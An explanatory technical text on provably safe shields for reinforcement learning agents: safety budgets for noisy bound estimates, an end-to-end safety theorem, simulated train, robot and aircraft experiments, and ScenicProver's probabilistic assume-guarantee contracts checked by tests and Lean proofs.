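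Using the larger of θmin·u and θmax·u would reject this command. Feng and colleagues use the example only as an illustration, and it is not among the four case studies whose obligations they proved.

The fourth obligation, monotonicity, is new. The second covers a single cycle with fixed bounds, but the shield may change the bounds before the next cycle. If tightening a bound could make the invariant false, the proof would fail even though the train's state had not changed.

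The following design meets the first three requirements but fails the fourth. A car travelling at 15 m/s is 30 m from a junction that is 20 m long, and cross traffic starts in 5 seconds. The shield has a lower bound p on the car's braking rate. If p is below 2 m/s², the invariant requires the car to be on course to clear the junction in time, and the controller lets the car only hold its speed. If p is 2 m/s² or more, the invariant requires the car to be able to stop before the junction, and the controller lets the car only brake. Either rule is safe as long as p stays the same.

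At first p is 1.8. The car holds its speed and would clear the junction after 3.3 seconds. Then a measurement raises p to 2.5, its true value. The controller switches to braking, and the car stops after 45 m, in the middle of the junction. A monotone invariant would require that the car can either clear the junction or stop before it, and the controller could do whichever is possible. Raising p could then add options but never remove them.

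Feng and colleagues swap the two directions of monotonicity in their formal list of requirements, contradicting their own definition. Their explanation and examples use the directions given here.

### A track of unknown slope

A slope that varies along the track is an unknown function, not an unknown number. Feng and colleagues write f(x) for the acceleration that the slope adds at position x. A bound on f at one point would be useless a metre further on if the slope could change arbitrarily, so the specification assumes that f is Lipschitz with constant k:

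|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ k·|x − z| for all positions x and z

This limits how fast the slope effect can change with distance. The specification also assumes that f(x) stays between −A and a known number F, which is smaller than B. It is unclear whether anyone can know k for a real track.

Before each control cycle, the shield computes a local bound, which is a number at least as large as f at the train's current position. To carry it into the next cycle, the model keeps a separate variable, y. The controller first lowers y to the new local bound if that is tighter. While the train moves, y grows at the rate

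y′ = kv

The true slope effect under the train changes at rate f′(x)·v, which is at most kv. So if y starts at or above f(x), it stays there, and the invariant can safely include y.

An old bound stays useful for longer on a more regular track. Feng and colleagues tested an irregular track with k = 0.002 and a very regular one with k = 0.00001, both with F = 2.5 m/s². At 30 m/s on the irregular track, a bound of 0.1 m/s² loosens by 0.06 m/s² every second, so after 40 seconds it is no better than F. On the regular track, it loosens by only 0.012 m/s² over the same 40 seconds.

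The braking distance takes two steps, here for a train at 30 m/s with B = 4 m/s² and y = 0.1 on the irregular track:

- With the global bound alone, the train brakes at no less than 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 m/s², so it stops within 300 m.
- Over those 300 m, the slope effect can rise by at most 0.002 × 300 = 0.6, to 0.7 m/s². The train therefore brakes at no less than 3.3 m/s² and stops within 136.4 m.

On the regular track, the second step gives 115.5 m. An expert could repeat the step, since the slope can change less over 136.4 m than over 300 m, and this would lower the result for the irregular track to about 124 m. The published specification stops after one round, which keeps the formulas shorter.

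The proof must show that braking preserves this calculation even though y keeps growing. For every metre the train travels while braking, y rises by k, but the remaining distance in the first step shrinks by at least one metre, so its contribution falls by at least k. The limit of 0.7 therefore never rises while the train brakes, and the argument from the basic model applies again. The controller may accelerate only if it passes a test that makes the same calculation for the end of the cycle, assuming that the train accelerates at A + F until then.

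### What the better bounds gain

Feng and colleagues used simulations to compare an agent with a fixed shield, an agent with a shield that updates its bounds, and an agent without a shield. The figures are average total rewards per episode after training, over three runs. For the trains, reaching the station earns 10, and delays reduce the total.

| Task | Fixed shield | Updating shield | No shield |
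|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one known route | 5.5 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| Train on varied routes, irregular track | 5.8 | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Train on varied routes, regular track | 5.8 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| Robot crossing a river | −5.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 4.5 | 6.6 | 6.7 |

Neither shielded agent ever crashed, while the agents without a shield crashed between 94 and 987 times during training, depending on the task. The robot with the fixed shield scored −5.0, the penalty for 50 steps without crossing, because its bounds never narrowed enough to permit a crossing anywhere.

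In the fixed-shield runs, the policy still received the estimated bounds as inputs, so the improvement comes from the wider range of permitted actions, not from extra information. But the size of the improvement depends on how poor the starting bounds are. Feng and colleagues describe their global slope bound for the first train as very conservative, and a designer who started with a better bound would gain less.

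### Other ways to state uncertainty

**Bounded disturbances.** Many safety analyses add to the equations an unknown term that can take any value within fixed limits at any moment. This is enough for a train with unknown θ and φ. For the varying slope, this method can express that f(x) stays between −A and F, but not that nearby points have similar slopes. A measurement at one point then gives no information about the slope over the next metre, so the stopping distance for the train on the irregular track is again 300 m.

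*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with a finite list of candidate models, each with its own dL proof. In every control cycle, the algorithm removes the models that contradict the last observed movement. The learner may then choose any action that all the remaining models permit, so its options widen as the list shrinks. If the correct model is on the list at the start, every state the system reaches is safe. Observations never contradict the correct model, so it stays on the list and the learner can take only actions that it permits.

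The researchers tested this method on a cruise control in which an unknown factor multiplied the effect of each acceleration command. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method had no safety violations, while their 2018 method, which relies on a single model, had 204 crashes.

The models on such a list can differ in kind. For example, an obstacle might stand still, move in a straight line or circle around a point. Bounds on a number do not easily express such differences, but the language of Feng and colleagues can encode some choices of this sort. Their aircraft example has an unknown that is 1 if the other aircraft follows the avoidance rules and 0 if it does not.

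A finite list of models can fail when the true value of a quantity lies between the listed values. Suppose three models assume braking rates of exactly 1.5, 1.75 and 2 m/s², but the true rate is 1.9. The first precise observation contradicts all three. Fulton and Platzer's basic algorithm permits an action if every remaining model permits it, so once no models remain, it permits every action. Sensor noise causes a similar problem, because one bad reading can remove the correct model.

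A **Gaussian process** is a probability distribution over functions. The designer chooses how strongly the function's values at nearby points are correlated. Given some measurements, the process provides an estimate and a margin of error for the value at every point. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) uses a Gaussian process to model the unknown part of a vehicle's motion. At each state, it takes a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability, then computes the states from which the vehicle can stay safe for any values within those ranges.

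Their small quadrotor learned to fly close to the ground without crashing. It also backed away from the wind of an unfamiliar fan, because the system takes over when measurements disagree with the model. Feng and colleagues' shield has no such check on its assumptions.

The probability applies to each state separately, so the chance that the range is wrong somewhere in a region can be much higher. Fisac and colleagues define a criterion for whole regions, but the numerical methods they cite can handle only about 25 points at a time. Their faster alternative gives only a local guarantee.

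*Scalable synthesis of safety certificates from data with application to learning-based control* (2017) explains why engineers accept these difficulties. If they assume only a Lipschitz condition, the system needs dense data and can hardly explore beyond it. Modeling the unknown function as a Gaussian process is a stronger assumption, but it generally gives a larger safe region. Feng and colleagues object that such assumptions are nearly impossible to validate experimentally.

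The objection has merit, because Gaussian process methods often need a Lipschitz condition too. For example, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) assumes Lipschitz dynamics, well-calibrated error margins and a nearly normal distribution of future states. Its experiments suggest that the last assumption holds in most of the environments tested. Still, a value for k is also an assumption, and a shield that uses it needs separate evidence for it.

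In a Markov decision process, each action has some probability of leading to each possible next state. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each unknown probability a set of values that contains the true one with high confidence. Under mild assumptions, its shield permits exactly the policies that are safe for every value in the sets. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the estimates, the shield and the policy together while the agent learns.

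Shields of this kind can permit an action that very rarely leads to harm, while a dL envelope must forbid it. But the second method requires a known, finite set of states. To use it for the train, an engineer would have to divide position and speed into cells and show that the cells represent the continuous motion accurately enough.

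## The safety budget and the end-to-end theorem

A shield that updates its bounds from noisy readings will occasionally compute a false one. The designer therefore sets a safety budget, which is the total probability of a false bound allowed during a run. The shield deducts the probability that each bound computed from noisy readings is false, and skips any bound whose probability exceeds what remains of the budget. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove that a system run this way stays safe with probability at least 1 minus the budget.

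### The theorem and its premises

The theorem holds for any agent in a compatible environment, which meets four conditions:

- Every state of the environment corresponds to a state of the model, and the machine can carry out every action that the model's controller may choose. Otherwise the shield could order a fallback action that the machine cannot perform.
- The constants have the values that the shield uses. The unknowns have true values that satisfy the assumptions and stay the same throughout the run. An unknown can be a function, so the slope may vary along the track but not from one day to the next.
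- Whenever the assumptions, the bounds and the invariant hold and the machine takes a permitted action, the plant model includes every movement that can follow.
- Each sensor reading follows the formula in the specification, with independent noise from the stated distribution.

The designer must also have proved the obligations on the specification. When the run starts, the initial bounds must be true and the invariant must hold. Let ε be the budget, and let s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on be the states at successive control cycles. The conclusion is:

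P(s_t is safe for every t ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − ε

The formula covers only one state per cycle, which is too few for some tasks. The robot that has to cross a river by a bridge moves at up to 2 m/s and makes a decision every second, so it can be 1 m short of the river at one decision and 1 m past it at the next. The safety condition applies only at the river itself, so both states count as safe even if the robot missed the bridge. The envelope proof also covers the moments between decisions, but only if the real motion follows the plant throughout the cycle. The definition of a compatible environment doesn't guarantee this, because it compares only the states at the beginning and end of the cycle.

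### One control cycle

In each cycle, the agent proposes an action. Its inference policy, which may also be learned, chooses which readings to combine into new bounds and how much of the budget to spend on each.

Suppose a train is moving at 30 m/s with 400 m left before the stopping point. It can accelerate or brake at 4 m/s², the slope adds at most 2.5 m/s², and the slope effect changes by at most 0.002 m/s² per metre. The remaining budget is 10⁻⁷, and the shield has no slope bound better than 2.5. One cycle of one second then runs as follows:

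1. The agent proposes to accelerate. It also asks for a new slope bound, based on a reading from 30 m back, and offers to spend 10⁻⁸ on it.
2. The shield checks that the budget covers this price and subtracts it, leaving 9 × 10⁻⁸.
3. The shield looks up the reading, which is 0.034 m/s². It adds 0.06 for the possible change in slope over 30 m and 0.006 for sensor noise, which gives a bound of 0.1.
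4. The new bound is tighter than 2.5, so the shield keeps it.
5. The shield puts the bound into the envelope's test. Accelerating for one second and then stopping takes at most 259 m, so the shield permits the action. With the old bound, the figure would have been 477 m, and the shield would have ordered the train to brake.
6. The train accelerates, and the next cycle begins.

The shield deducts from the safety budget for each bound, even if the result is no tighter than the old one. If it restored the budget in those cases, the agent could keep trying once it had a good bound, because most new attempts would be looser and use none of the budget. Eventually an unlucky reading would produce a bound below the true value, and the shield would keep it because it was tighter than the others.

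The agent can use each reading in only one cycle. A reading counts as used as soon as the agent requests it, even if the shield then skips the bound for lack of budget. After the cycle, the new bounds and the train's movements may reveal something about the reading's value, so an agent that could reuse readings could choose the ones that happened to be favourable.

For the same reason, the agent does not see readings before it chooses among them. In the experiments, its neural networks received the state, the current bounds, the number of unused readings and the remaining budget. The theorem would still hold if the agent were given the true slope, because the slope would not help it predict the noise in an unused reading.

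Finally, every local bound needs a default value that requires no measurement, so that the shield can evaluate its test even in a cycle with no readings. For the train, the default is the limit of 2.5 m/s².

### Why the probabilities add up to at most ε

The proof shows what can go wrong in one cycle and then extends the result to a whole run. Feng and colleagues call the system consistent when the assumptions, the current bounds and the invariant are true, and every stored bound was true when the shield computed it. Suppose the system is consistent and the next cycle spends an amount δ (delta) of the budget. Then it is still consistent after the cycle with probability at least 1 − δ:

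- **Updating the bounds.** Each new bound is false with probability at most its price. By the union bound, the chance that any of them is false is at most δ. If all are true, the monotonicity obligation ensures that tightening them leaves the invariant true.
- **Checking the action.** The specification guarantees that the controller always permits at least one action. The shield therefore always has a fallback, and the machine takes a permitted action.
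- **Acting.** In a compatible environment, the plant includes the movement that follows. The obligation to preserve the invariant then ensures that it still holds.

A consistent system is safe because the invariant implies safety. The union bound does not require independent errors, so the shield may compute several bounds from the same readings within one cycle. For example, the same readings can give both a lower and an upper limit on the effectiveness of the brakes.

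The published proof sketch moves from one cycle to the whole run in a single sentence, but the missing argument is short. Let qₙ(r) be the highest possible probability that the system becomes inconsistent within n cycles when the remaining budget is r. With no cycles left, this probability is zero. If the next cycle spends δ, then

qₙ₊₁(r) ≤ δ + qₙ(r − δ)

If qₙ(r − δ) is at most r − δ, the right-hand side is at most r. By induction, the probability is at most r for any number of cycles, and r is ε at the start.

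The argument works even if the agent decides how much of the safety budget to use as it goes along, because the agent fixes each amount before the shield uses the corresponding readings. In the formal algorithm, the sensor takes a measurement only when the shield requests it. Real sensors measure earlier, but the result is the same if the shield hides each value until the point when it would have requested the measurement.

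The probability of an accident can be well below ε, because a false bound does not always cause one. The slope estimate may be only slightly too gentle, or the agent may not drive close enough to the limit for the error to matter.

### After the budget runs out

A shielded system's total risk stops growing once the safety budget is used up, because the risk comes only from computing new bounds. By contrast, a machine with a fixed chance of failure every hour accumulates risk for as long as it runs. After the budget is used up, the shield continues to check actions with the bounds it already has. If those bounds are true, the envelope proof guarantees that the system stays safe indefinitely.

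Global bounds remain true, but a slope bound applies only at one position. The specification language lets the shield derive new bounds from old ones. Suppose the slope effect is at most 0.1 m/s² at some point on the track. If the train later passes within 50 m of that point, the slope effect there is at most 0.1 + 0.002 × 50 = 0.2 m/s². This calculation uses no new reading, so it adds no chance of error. A train that runs on the same track every day can keep using the slope bounds from its early readings.

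An agent that uses its safety budget carelessly can lose the ability to adapt. At 10⁻⁹ per second, a budget of 10⁻⁷ lasts 100 seconds. If the train enters unfamiliar track after that, the shield has to return to the default of 2.5 m/s², which keeps the train safe but makes it slow.

An agent can also make a budget last forever by using half of what remains for each new bound. The shield has to add a safety margin to each bound, but if the noise is normally distributed, the margin grows slowly as the permitted chance of error shrinks. With a budget of 10⁻⁷, the first bound uses 5 × 10⁻⁸ and needs a margin of 5.3 standard deviations, while the twentieth uses about 10⁻¹³ and needs 7.4.

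### Budgets over many episodes

The theorem covers one run, but learning usually takes thousands of runs. If the environment stays the same, the designer can treat all of training as one run with one budget. If each episode has a new environment, such as a different track, the shield starts each episode with fresh bounds and a fresh budget, and the designer adds up the budgets.

With the budgets that Feng and colleagues chose (10⁻³ in total for the train on a single route, 10⁻⁷ per episode in the other tasks), the totals are:

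| Task | Training steps | Longest possible episode | Minimum number of episodes | Bound on the chance of any unsafe state during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one route | 80,000 | 100 steps | 800 | 10 in 10,000 |
| Train on varied routes | 400,000 | 100 steps | 4,000 | at least 4 in 10,000 |
| Robot crossing a river | 400,000 | 50 steps | 8,000 | at least 8 in 10,000 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 400,000 | 40 steps | 10,000 | at least 10 in 10,000 |

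The last three bounds are minimums because episodes can end early. If the average train journey took 40 steps, training would include 10,000 journeys, and the bound would be 10 in 10,000.

The same addition applies after training. If an operator runs 1,000 trains that each make 20 stops a day, they make 7.3 million stops a year. At 10⁻⁷ per stop, the bound on the chance of at least one unsafe stop that year is 73%, which is too high to guarantee safety. A budget of 10⁻¹⁰ per stop would reduce the bound to less than 0.1%. With normally distributed noise, a bound that uses the whole budget would then need a margin of 6.4 standard deviations instead of 5.2.

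### The four simulated tasks

Feng and colleagues trained agents with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. On each task, they compared no shield, a fixed shield and an adaptive shield, which updates its bounds. They trained every agent three times with different random seeds. When a shield overrode an action, the agent stored the action it had proposed together with the outcome, so it could learn what happens when it proposes a forbidden action.

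Only the agents without a shield crashed. Their averages over the three runs were:

| Task | Crashes in training | Crashes in a 10,000-step test afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Train on one route | 111 | 1.3 |
| Train on varied routes, irregular track | 103 | 0 |
| Train on varied routes, regular track | 94 | 0.7 |
| Robot crossing a river | 326 | 0.7 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987 | 25 |

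**The Sisyphean train** repeatedly approaches the same hilltop station. It starts 1,000 m away at 30 m/s and has to stop within the last 100 m. It gains 10 points for stopping there, loses 10 for overshooting and loses 0.05 for each second of travel. If every journey ends at the station, the average returns correspond to journey times of about 34 seconds without a shield, 60 with the adaptive shield and 90 with the fixed one. The adaptive shield therefore avoids roughly half of the delay that the fixed shield adds.

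The measurement noise in this task is uniform between −0.3 and 0.3 m/s², so the shield uses a general inequality to calculate its margin. Chebyshev's inequality uses only the spread of the noise, while Hoeffding's also uses the noise's fixed limits. Suppose the shield averages 20 readings and spends 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ from its safety budget. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.37 m/s². Chebyshev's gives about 77 m/s², which is useless when the slope effect is known to be at most 3. In the experiment, the agent that used Chebyshev's inequality had a return of 5.4, about the same as the fixed shield's 5.5.

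**The versatile train** has a new track in every episode, and its agent also learns an inference policy. At each step, this policy determines whether to combine all the unused readings and how much of the safety budget to allocate to the result.

In the river crossing, the robot has a lamp that reveals the bridge from up to 5 m away, but using it lowers the robot's score. The readings become more accurate as the robot approaches the river.

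The collision avoidance task is a simplified version of ACAS X, a system that advises pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The agent flies one of two aircraft that will meet in 40 seconds, and it controls its vertical acceleration, up to 3 m/s² in either direction. The other aircraft, the intruder, may or may not follow the avoidance rules. The agent earns 10 points for avoiding a collision and loses 30 for causing one. It also loses points for leaving its planned altitude and gains points while it has proof that the intruder follows the rules.

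Feng and colleagues give the required vertical separation as 500 m in one passage and 200 m in another. Only 200 m fits the theorem's starting condition. The intruder's altitude can be up to 2,000 m above or below the agent's starting altitude, and the agent can climb or descend at most 2,400 m in 40 seconds. If the required separation were 500 m, the agent might have to climb or descend 2,500 m, and the invariant would be false at the start.

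We can see from the same numbers why the fixed shield performs poorly here. With 2,000 m as the only limit, the agent must always be able to reach 2,200 m above or below its starting altitude. It can still do so after one second of level flight, but not after two, so it has to begin a steep climb or descent almost immediately, wherever the intruder actually is.

The agent without a shield earned a slightly higher return than the one with an adaptive shield, 6.7 against 6.6, even though it crashed in about 10% of episodes in both training and testing. Training included 10,000 episodes and the test included 250, each lasting 40 steps. Training did not make collisions rarer, because a policy that flew smoothly but collided in one of every ten encounters could still earn a good average return.

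### What the agents learned about measuring

The versatile train had to balance two sources of error. A slope reading becomes less useful as the train moves away from where the sensor took it, which favours using new readings at once, but waiting for more readings lets the noise average out.

On the irregular track, the sensor noise had a spread of only 0.001 m/s², so one reading needs a noise margin of 0.005 m/s² to be correct with probability 1 − 10⁻⁷. But a reading from 600 m back needs another 1.2 m/s² to allow for changes in the slope. On the regular track, the sensor was much noisier, with a spread of 1 m/s². A single reading there needs a margin of 5.2 m/s², more than twice the largest possible slope effect, but combining 100 readings reduces this to 0.52 m/s². Distance hardly matters on this track, since 1,000 m adds only 0.01 m/s².

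Feng and colleagues compared the learned inference policy with two fixed schedules. The average returns were:

| When the shield combines readings | Irregular track, precise sensor | Regular track, noisy sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| Every 20 steps | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| When the learned policy chooses | 9.1 | 9.1 |

On the irregular track, the learned policy scored 0.5 points less than combining readings at every step, so the results do not support their conclusion that it matches the best schedule on both kinds of track. The results do support the weaker claim that one learning method can find a good policy for either track, while each fixed schedule does well on only one. The returns also include a bonus of 0.1 per step while some budget remains, so they do not measure driving alone.

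Plots of individual journeys agree with these results. The train combined readings more often on the irregular track and in larger batches on the regular one. On both tracks, it stopped using its safety budget near the end of the journey, when it had to brake regardless of the slope.

The robot learned to look for the information it needed. It walked towards the river with its lamp off, turned the lamp on when it was close, and followed the bank until it detected the bridge. Then it used some of its safety budget on a bound for the bridge's position and crossed. Nobody programmed this sequence; the robot learned it because the shield allowed a crossing only where the bounds proved it safe, so the robot could get the reward only by finding the bridge first. The robot without a shield scored about as well, but it sometimes fell into the river even after training.

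In the aircraft task, two pieces of evidence could show that the intruder was following the rules: a radio call after 5 seconds and an analysis of its path after 10. Each has a 10⁻⁴ probability of wrongly identifying a rule-breaking intruder as compliant. This exceeds the budget of 10⁻⁷, so the shield cannot accept either one alone. The two are independent, so the chance that both are wrong is 10⁻⁸, which is within the budget.

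Each test also misses 10% of compliant intruders, so the shield can identify only 81% of them. When it identifies one, the intruder's range of possible altitudes narrows and the agent can make a gentler manoeuvre.

### How much the budget affects performance

Feng and colleagues also repeated the experiments with larger and smaller budgets. Two of the tasks responded clearly:

| Budget per episode | Return of the train on regular track | Crashes of that train in training | Return of the aircraft |
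|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 10.2 | 124 | 10.1 |
| 10⁻³ | 9.4 | 0.3 | 8.9 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 9.4 | 0 | 8.4 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 9.1 | 0 | 6.6 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 8.6 | 0 | 6.0 |

Reducing the train's safety budget from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ lowered its return by only 3%, because the margin for normally distributed noise grows slowly as the budget shrinks. The aircraft's return fell by about a quarter over the same range, because its shield requires only one of the two pieces of evidence about the intruder at 10⁻³ but both at 10⁻⁷.

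With a budget of 10⁻¹, the train crashed about as often as it did with no shield. This agrees with the theorem, because the budget allows a false bound in up to one episode in ten, and 124 crashes in at least 4,000 episodes is about 3% at most. The 0.3 in the next row means one crash in three training runs, which is also within the limit.

These crashes show that false bounds can cause accidents in the simulation and that smaller budgets prevent them. In the other tasks, the budget had almost no effect on the number of crashes. The robot crashed once in three runs at a budget of 10⁻¹, and the aircraft and the train on irregular track never crashed at any budget. On the irregular track, the sensor is so precise that a false bound is typically wrong by only a few thousandths of a metre per second squared.

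### Computing cost

The shield accounted for between 2.5% and 14.3% of total training time. In the slowest task, the Sisyphean train, it took 2.4 milliseconds per step. The time per step matters more for a deployed machine, because the percentages also depend on how long the neural networks take to train. A machine that makes one decision per second could easily run the shield at every step.

Computing bounds takes most of the running time, and that time grows in proportion to the number of readings the shield combines. Checking an action means evaluating one short formula. Feng and colleagues wrote their shield in unoptimised Python, so a production version would probably be faster.

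### What zero crashes can show

On each kind of track, the versatile train with an adaptive shield completed at least 12,000 episodes over the three training runs without a crash. If the probability of a crash were 1 in 4,000 per episode, the chance of seeing none in 12,000 would be about 5%, so these runs support a crash rate below about 1 in 4,000 with 95% confidence. That bound is 2,500 times higher than the guaranteed 10⁻⁷, so the evidence for the guarantee comes from the proof.

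In most of the tasks, the crash counts are not enough to tell a strict budget from a loose one. The Sisyphean train, for example, did not crash with a budget of 1, for which the theorem guarantees nothing.

The experiments test the software, since a serious programming error in the shield would probably have caused crashes. They also show that the shield leaves an agent enough freedom to learn something useful.

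The simulations do not test whether the theorem's premises hold in the physical world. Feng and colleagues programmed the simulators to follow the same equations as the models and to draw noise from the distributions that the shields assume. The simulated hills are sine curves, so the researchers could calculate limits on their steepness in advance. In the aircraft simulation, the intruder's acceleration stayed the same throughout the encounter, although the proof allows it to change.

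The one mismatch in the published specifications is harmless. The formula for the aircraft's evidence assumes that a compliant intruder always passes both tests, but the simulated tests miss 10% of compliant intruders. A missed identification has the same effect as a reading that never arrived, which the theorem allows. The shield stays conservative in that case.

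## Contracts that combine proofs, tests and assumptions

To build a shield, an expert has to model the physics of the whole machine and the noise of its sensors. This is rarely possible for a car that estimates distances with a camera, because the model would have to predict the camera's errors from the weather, the light and the shape of the car in front. ScenicProver suits such systems better, because its contracts can use simulation tests where nobody can write a proof.

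The main example of Vin and colleagues is a simplified emergency braking system with three components:

- The perception system estimates the distance to the car in front. It contains a radar, a laser sensor, a camera and a filter that outputs the median of their readings.
- The control system turns this estimate into a throttle command.
- The actuator carries out the command.

### From a scenario program to a trace

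The probability in the final claim refers to a program written in Scenic. As *Scenic* (2020) explains, such a program assigns distributions to the features of a scene and to the behaviour of its agents over time. It can also impose hard constraints that every scene must meet. ScenicProver produces one run as follows:

1. It draws a starting scene from the program, such as a narrow car ahead in snow.
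2. Each component computes its outputs from its sensors, the outputs of other components and its own stored state.
3. The simulator advances the world by one time step in response, with some randomness in what other road users do.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the simulator ends the run.

A trace is a finite list of states that records the environment and the values of all components at each time step of a run. ScenicProver treats components as deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the starting scene and the simulator. The program, the simulator and the system together determine how likely each trace is.

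### Contracts as statements about traces

A contract is a pair of formulas, an assumption A and a guarantee G. A trace satisfies the contract if G is true or A is false. The formulas can contain words such as "always" and "next", as well as arithmetic on the values in the trace. In the braking system, with speeds in metres per time step, the main guarantees are:

| Component | Guarantee |
|---|---|
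| Perception | Whenever the car is behind another car, the estimated distance is within 0.1 m of the true one |
| Control | If the estimate is at most the buffer distance plus 0.1 m, the command is full braking |
| Actuator | After a full braking command, the speed drops by 0.9 in one time step, or to zero |

Together, these guarantees mean that the car slows down when the true distance falls to the buffer distance, because the estimate is then at most 0.1 m too high and the control system commands full braking. The buffer must leave enough room for the car to stay more than 5 m from the one in front. At 5.4 m per step, the highest speed the whole-car contract covers, the car takes six steps and 18.9 m to stop.

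A trace that violates a contract's assumptions satisfies the contract, whatever else happens in it. The contract for the whole car assumes, among other things, that neither car's speed drops by more than 0.9 metres per step in one time step. If the car in front hits a wall and stops instantly, the run counts as a success even if the second car then hits the first. Because a reported probability can include such runs, it means little without its list of assumptions.

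The perception contract is easy to write here because the system outputs a single distance. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) derives contracts from data for the vision systems of an electric vehicle that tracks its lane and a farm robot that follows crop rows. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines a perception contract as a map from each physical state to a set of possible outputs. The set must contain whatever the real perception system outputs in that state, at least in some range of environments, and a safety proof can then use the sets in place of the neural network.

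*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies perception contracts to an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates. The method can also find conditions, such as a low sun, in which the system may be unsafe. ScenicProver allows a contract to fail sometimes and bounds how often it does.

The bound is the number p that a verification procedure returns for a chosen confidence c. In symbols, the procedure is sound for a contract if

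P(p ≤ true probability that a trace satisfies the contract) ≥ c

The outer probability refers to repetitions of the procedure, which can be a test, a proof or an assumption.

### Tests and the Clopper-Pearson bound

For a test, ScenicProver simulates n runs and counts the k runs that satisfy the contract. It then computes a lower bound with a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The bound is the pass rate p that solves

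P(at least k passes in n runs, if each run passes with probability p) = 1 − c

At any lower pass rate, a result this good would be even less likely. If all n runs pass, the left-hand side is pⁿ, so

p = (1 − c)^(1/n)

At 99.9% confidence, 1,000 runs without a failure give a lower bound on the success rate of 0.001^(1/1000), or about 99.31%, and 2,000 give about 99.66%. Doubling the number of runs roughly halves the upper bound on the failure rate, from 0.69% to 0.34%.

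Failed runs lower the bound. In one test of the braking system's perception, 3,374 of 3,594 runs (93.88%) passed, which gives a bound of 92.55%. Further testing would narrow the gap between the pass rate and the bound, but it could not raise the bound much above 94% unless the perception system improved.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and come from the same distribution, and that the number of runs does not depend on their results. Vin and colleagues fixed the testing time rather than the number of runs, which probably makes little difference. A tester who stopped as soon as the bound looked good enough would report false bounds more often than the stated confidence allows. The bound also applies only to the simulated system, so a claim about the road needs separate evidence of how closely the simulator matches it.

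### Proofs in Lean

A proof requires no simulation and covers every trace. But a ScenicProver component can contain any Python code, which is too much to translate into Lean. Vin and colleagues therefore formalised only a small part of Scenic that includes arithmetic, minimum, maximum, rounding up and down, and a few other functions. For a component that uses only this part, ScenicProver writes a Lean file with the translated component, its contract and the statement to prove. The user adds the proof, and Lean checks it.

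The exported statements use a Lean library from *LeanLTL* (Vin and Miller, 2025) for linear temporal logic (LTL), a standard logic for properties that change over time. To express "eventually, the distance is below 100", plain LTL must treat "the distance is below 100" as a unit that is true or false at each step, with no access to the distance itself. It therefore cannot deduce that a distance that falls by at least 1 at each step until it reaches zero must eventually drop below 100.

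Extensions of LTL add arithmetic, usually of a kind that automatic tools can handle. Many physical models go beyond this, for example by multiplying two variables or using trigonometric functions. LeanLTL allows any Lean expression inside a temporal formula and leaves the difficult steps to the user.

One of its examples is a whole number n that starts at 5 and is squared at every step. The proof that n is always at least 5 uses induction over time. A library command reduces the temporal formula to ordinary logic, which leaves the goal of showing that if n is at least 5, then n² is too. A standard Lean procedure for nonlinear inequalities completes the proof.

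Runs in ScenicProver are finite, so the operator "next" needs a defined meaning in the last state, which has no successor. LeanLTL provides a strong version, which makes any statement about the next state false there, and a weak version, which makes it true. Choosing the wrong version can make a contract impossible to satisfy at the end of a run, or trivially true there.

In the braking system, Lean checks the control guarantee, which comes from a safety filter behind an ordinary throttle controller. The filter works like a shield, so the controller itself needs no proof. Lean also checks a formula for the median filter. In the published output, that formula compares one pair of readings twice and leaves out another, so it returns the highest reading, not the median, whenever the highest comes from the second sensor. This may be a misprint, since the correct formula compares all three pairs.

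### Assumptions with a number attached

A manufacturer's evidence about a component may be good but impossible to turn into a proof or a simulation. In that case, users can enter a contract with a probability and confidence they choose, and ScenicProver treats these numbers as if a sound procedure had returned them. Users can also enter placeholders and decide later how to support them.

The braking system relies on four such contracts:

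| Component | What Vin and colleagues assume | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Error of at most 0.1 m if the car in front is at least 1.8 m wide | Certain |
| Laser | Error of at most 0.1 m without rain or snow | Certain |
| Speedometer | The reading equals the true speed | Certain |
| Brakes | Full braking slows the car as in the actuator guarantee | At least 99%, with 99.9% confidence |

They argue that sensor makers have to meet regulations of their own and that a manufacturer could test the brakes separately. The 99% figure is an example and does not come from a brake test.

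ScenicProver prints the argument as an assurance case, a tree that shows the evidence for each claim and the rule used to combine it. The tree labels every assumption as such, so a regulator can see which numbers come from tests.

### Rules for combining evidence

ScenicProver uses five operations to combine contracts. In the table, p₁ and p₂ are the bounds for two contracts, and w is the share of runs that meet the first contract's assumption.

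| Operation | Purpose | Bound for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | Replace a contract with one that follows from it | p₁ |
| Composition | Combine contracts on different components | p₁ + p₂ − 1 |
| Conjunction | Combine contracts on one component, each guarantee under its own assumption | p₁ + p₂ − 1 |
| Strong merge | Combine contracts on one component for runs that meet both assumptions | p₁ + p₂ − 1 |
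| Weak merge | Combine contracts on one component that cover different conditions | w·p₁ + (1 − w)·p₂ |

*Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) describes **refinement** as relaxing a contract's assumptions and strengthening its guarantees. Every trace that satisfies the stricter contract also satisfies the looser one it refines, so the bound carries over unchanged. The final step of the braking argument is a refinement from "the components meet their contracts" to "the car keeps its distance". This step involves nonlinear arithmetic, and Vin and colleagues proved it by hand in Lean.

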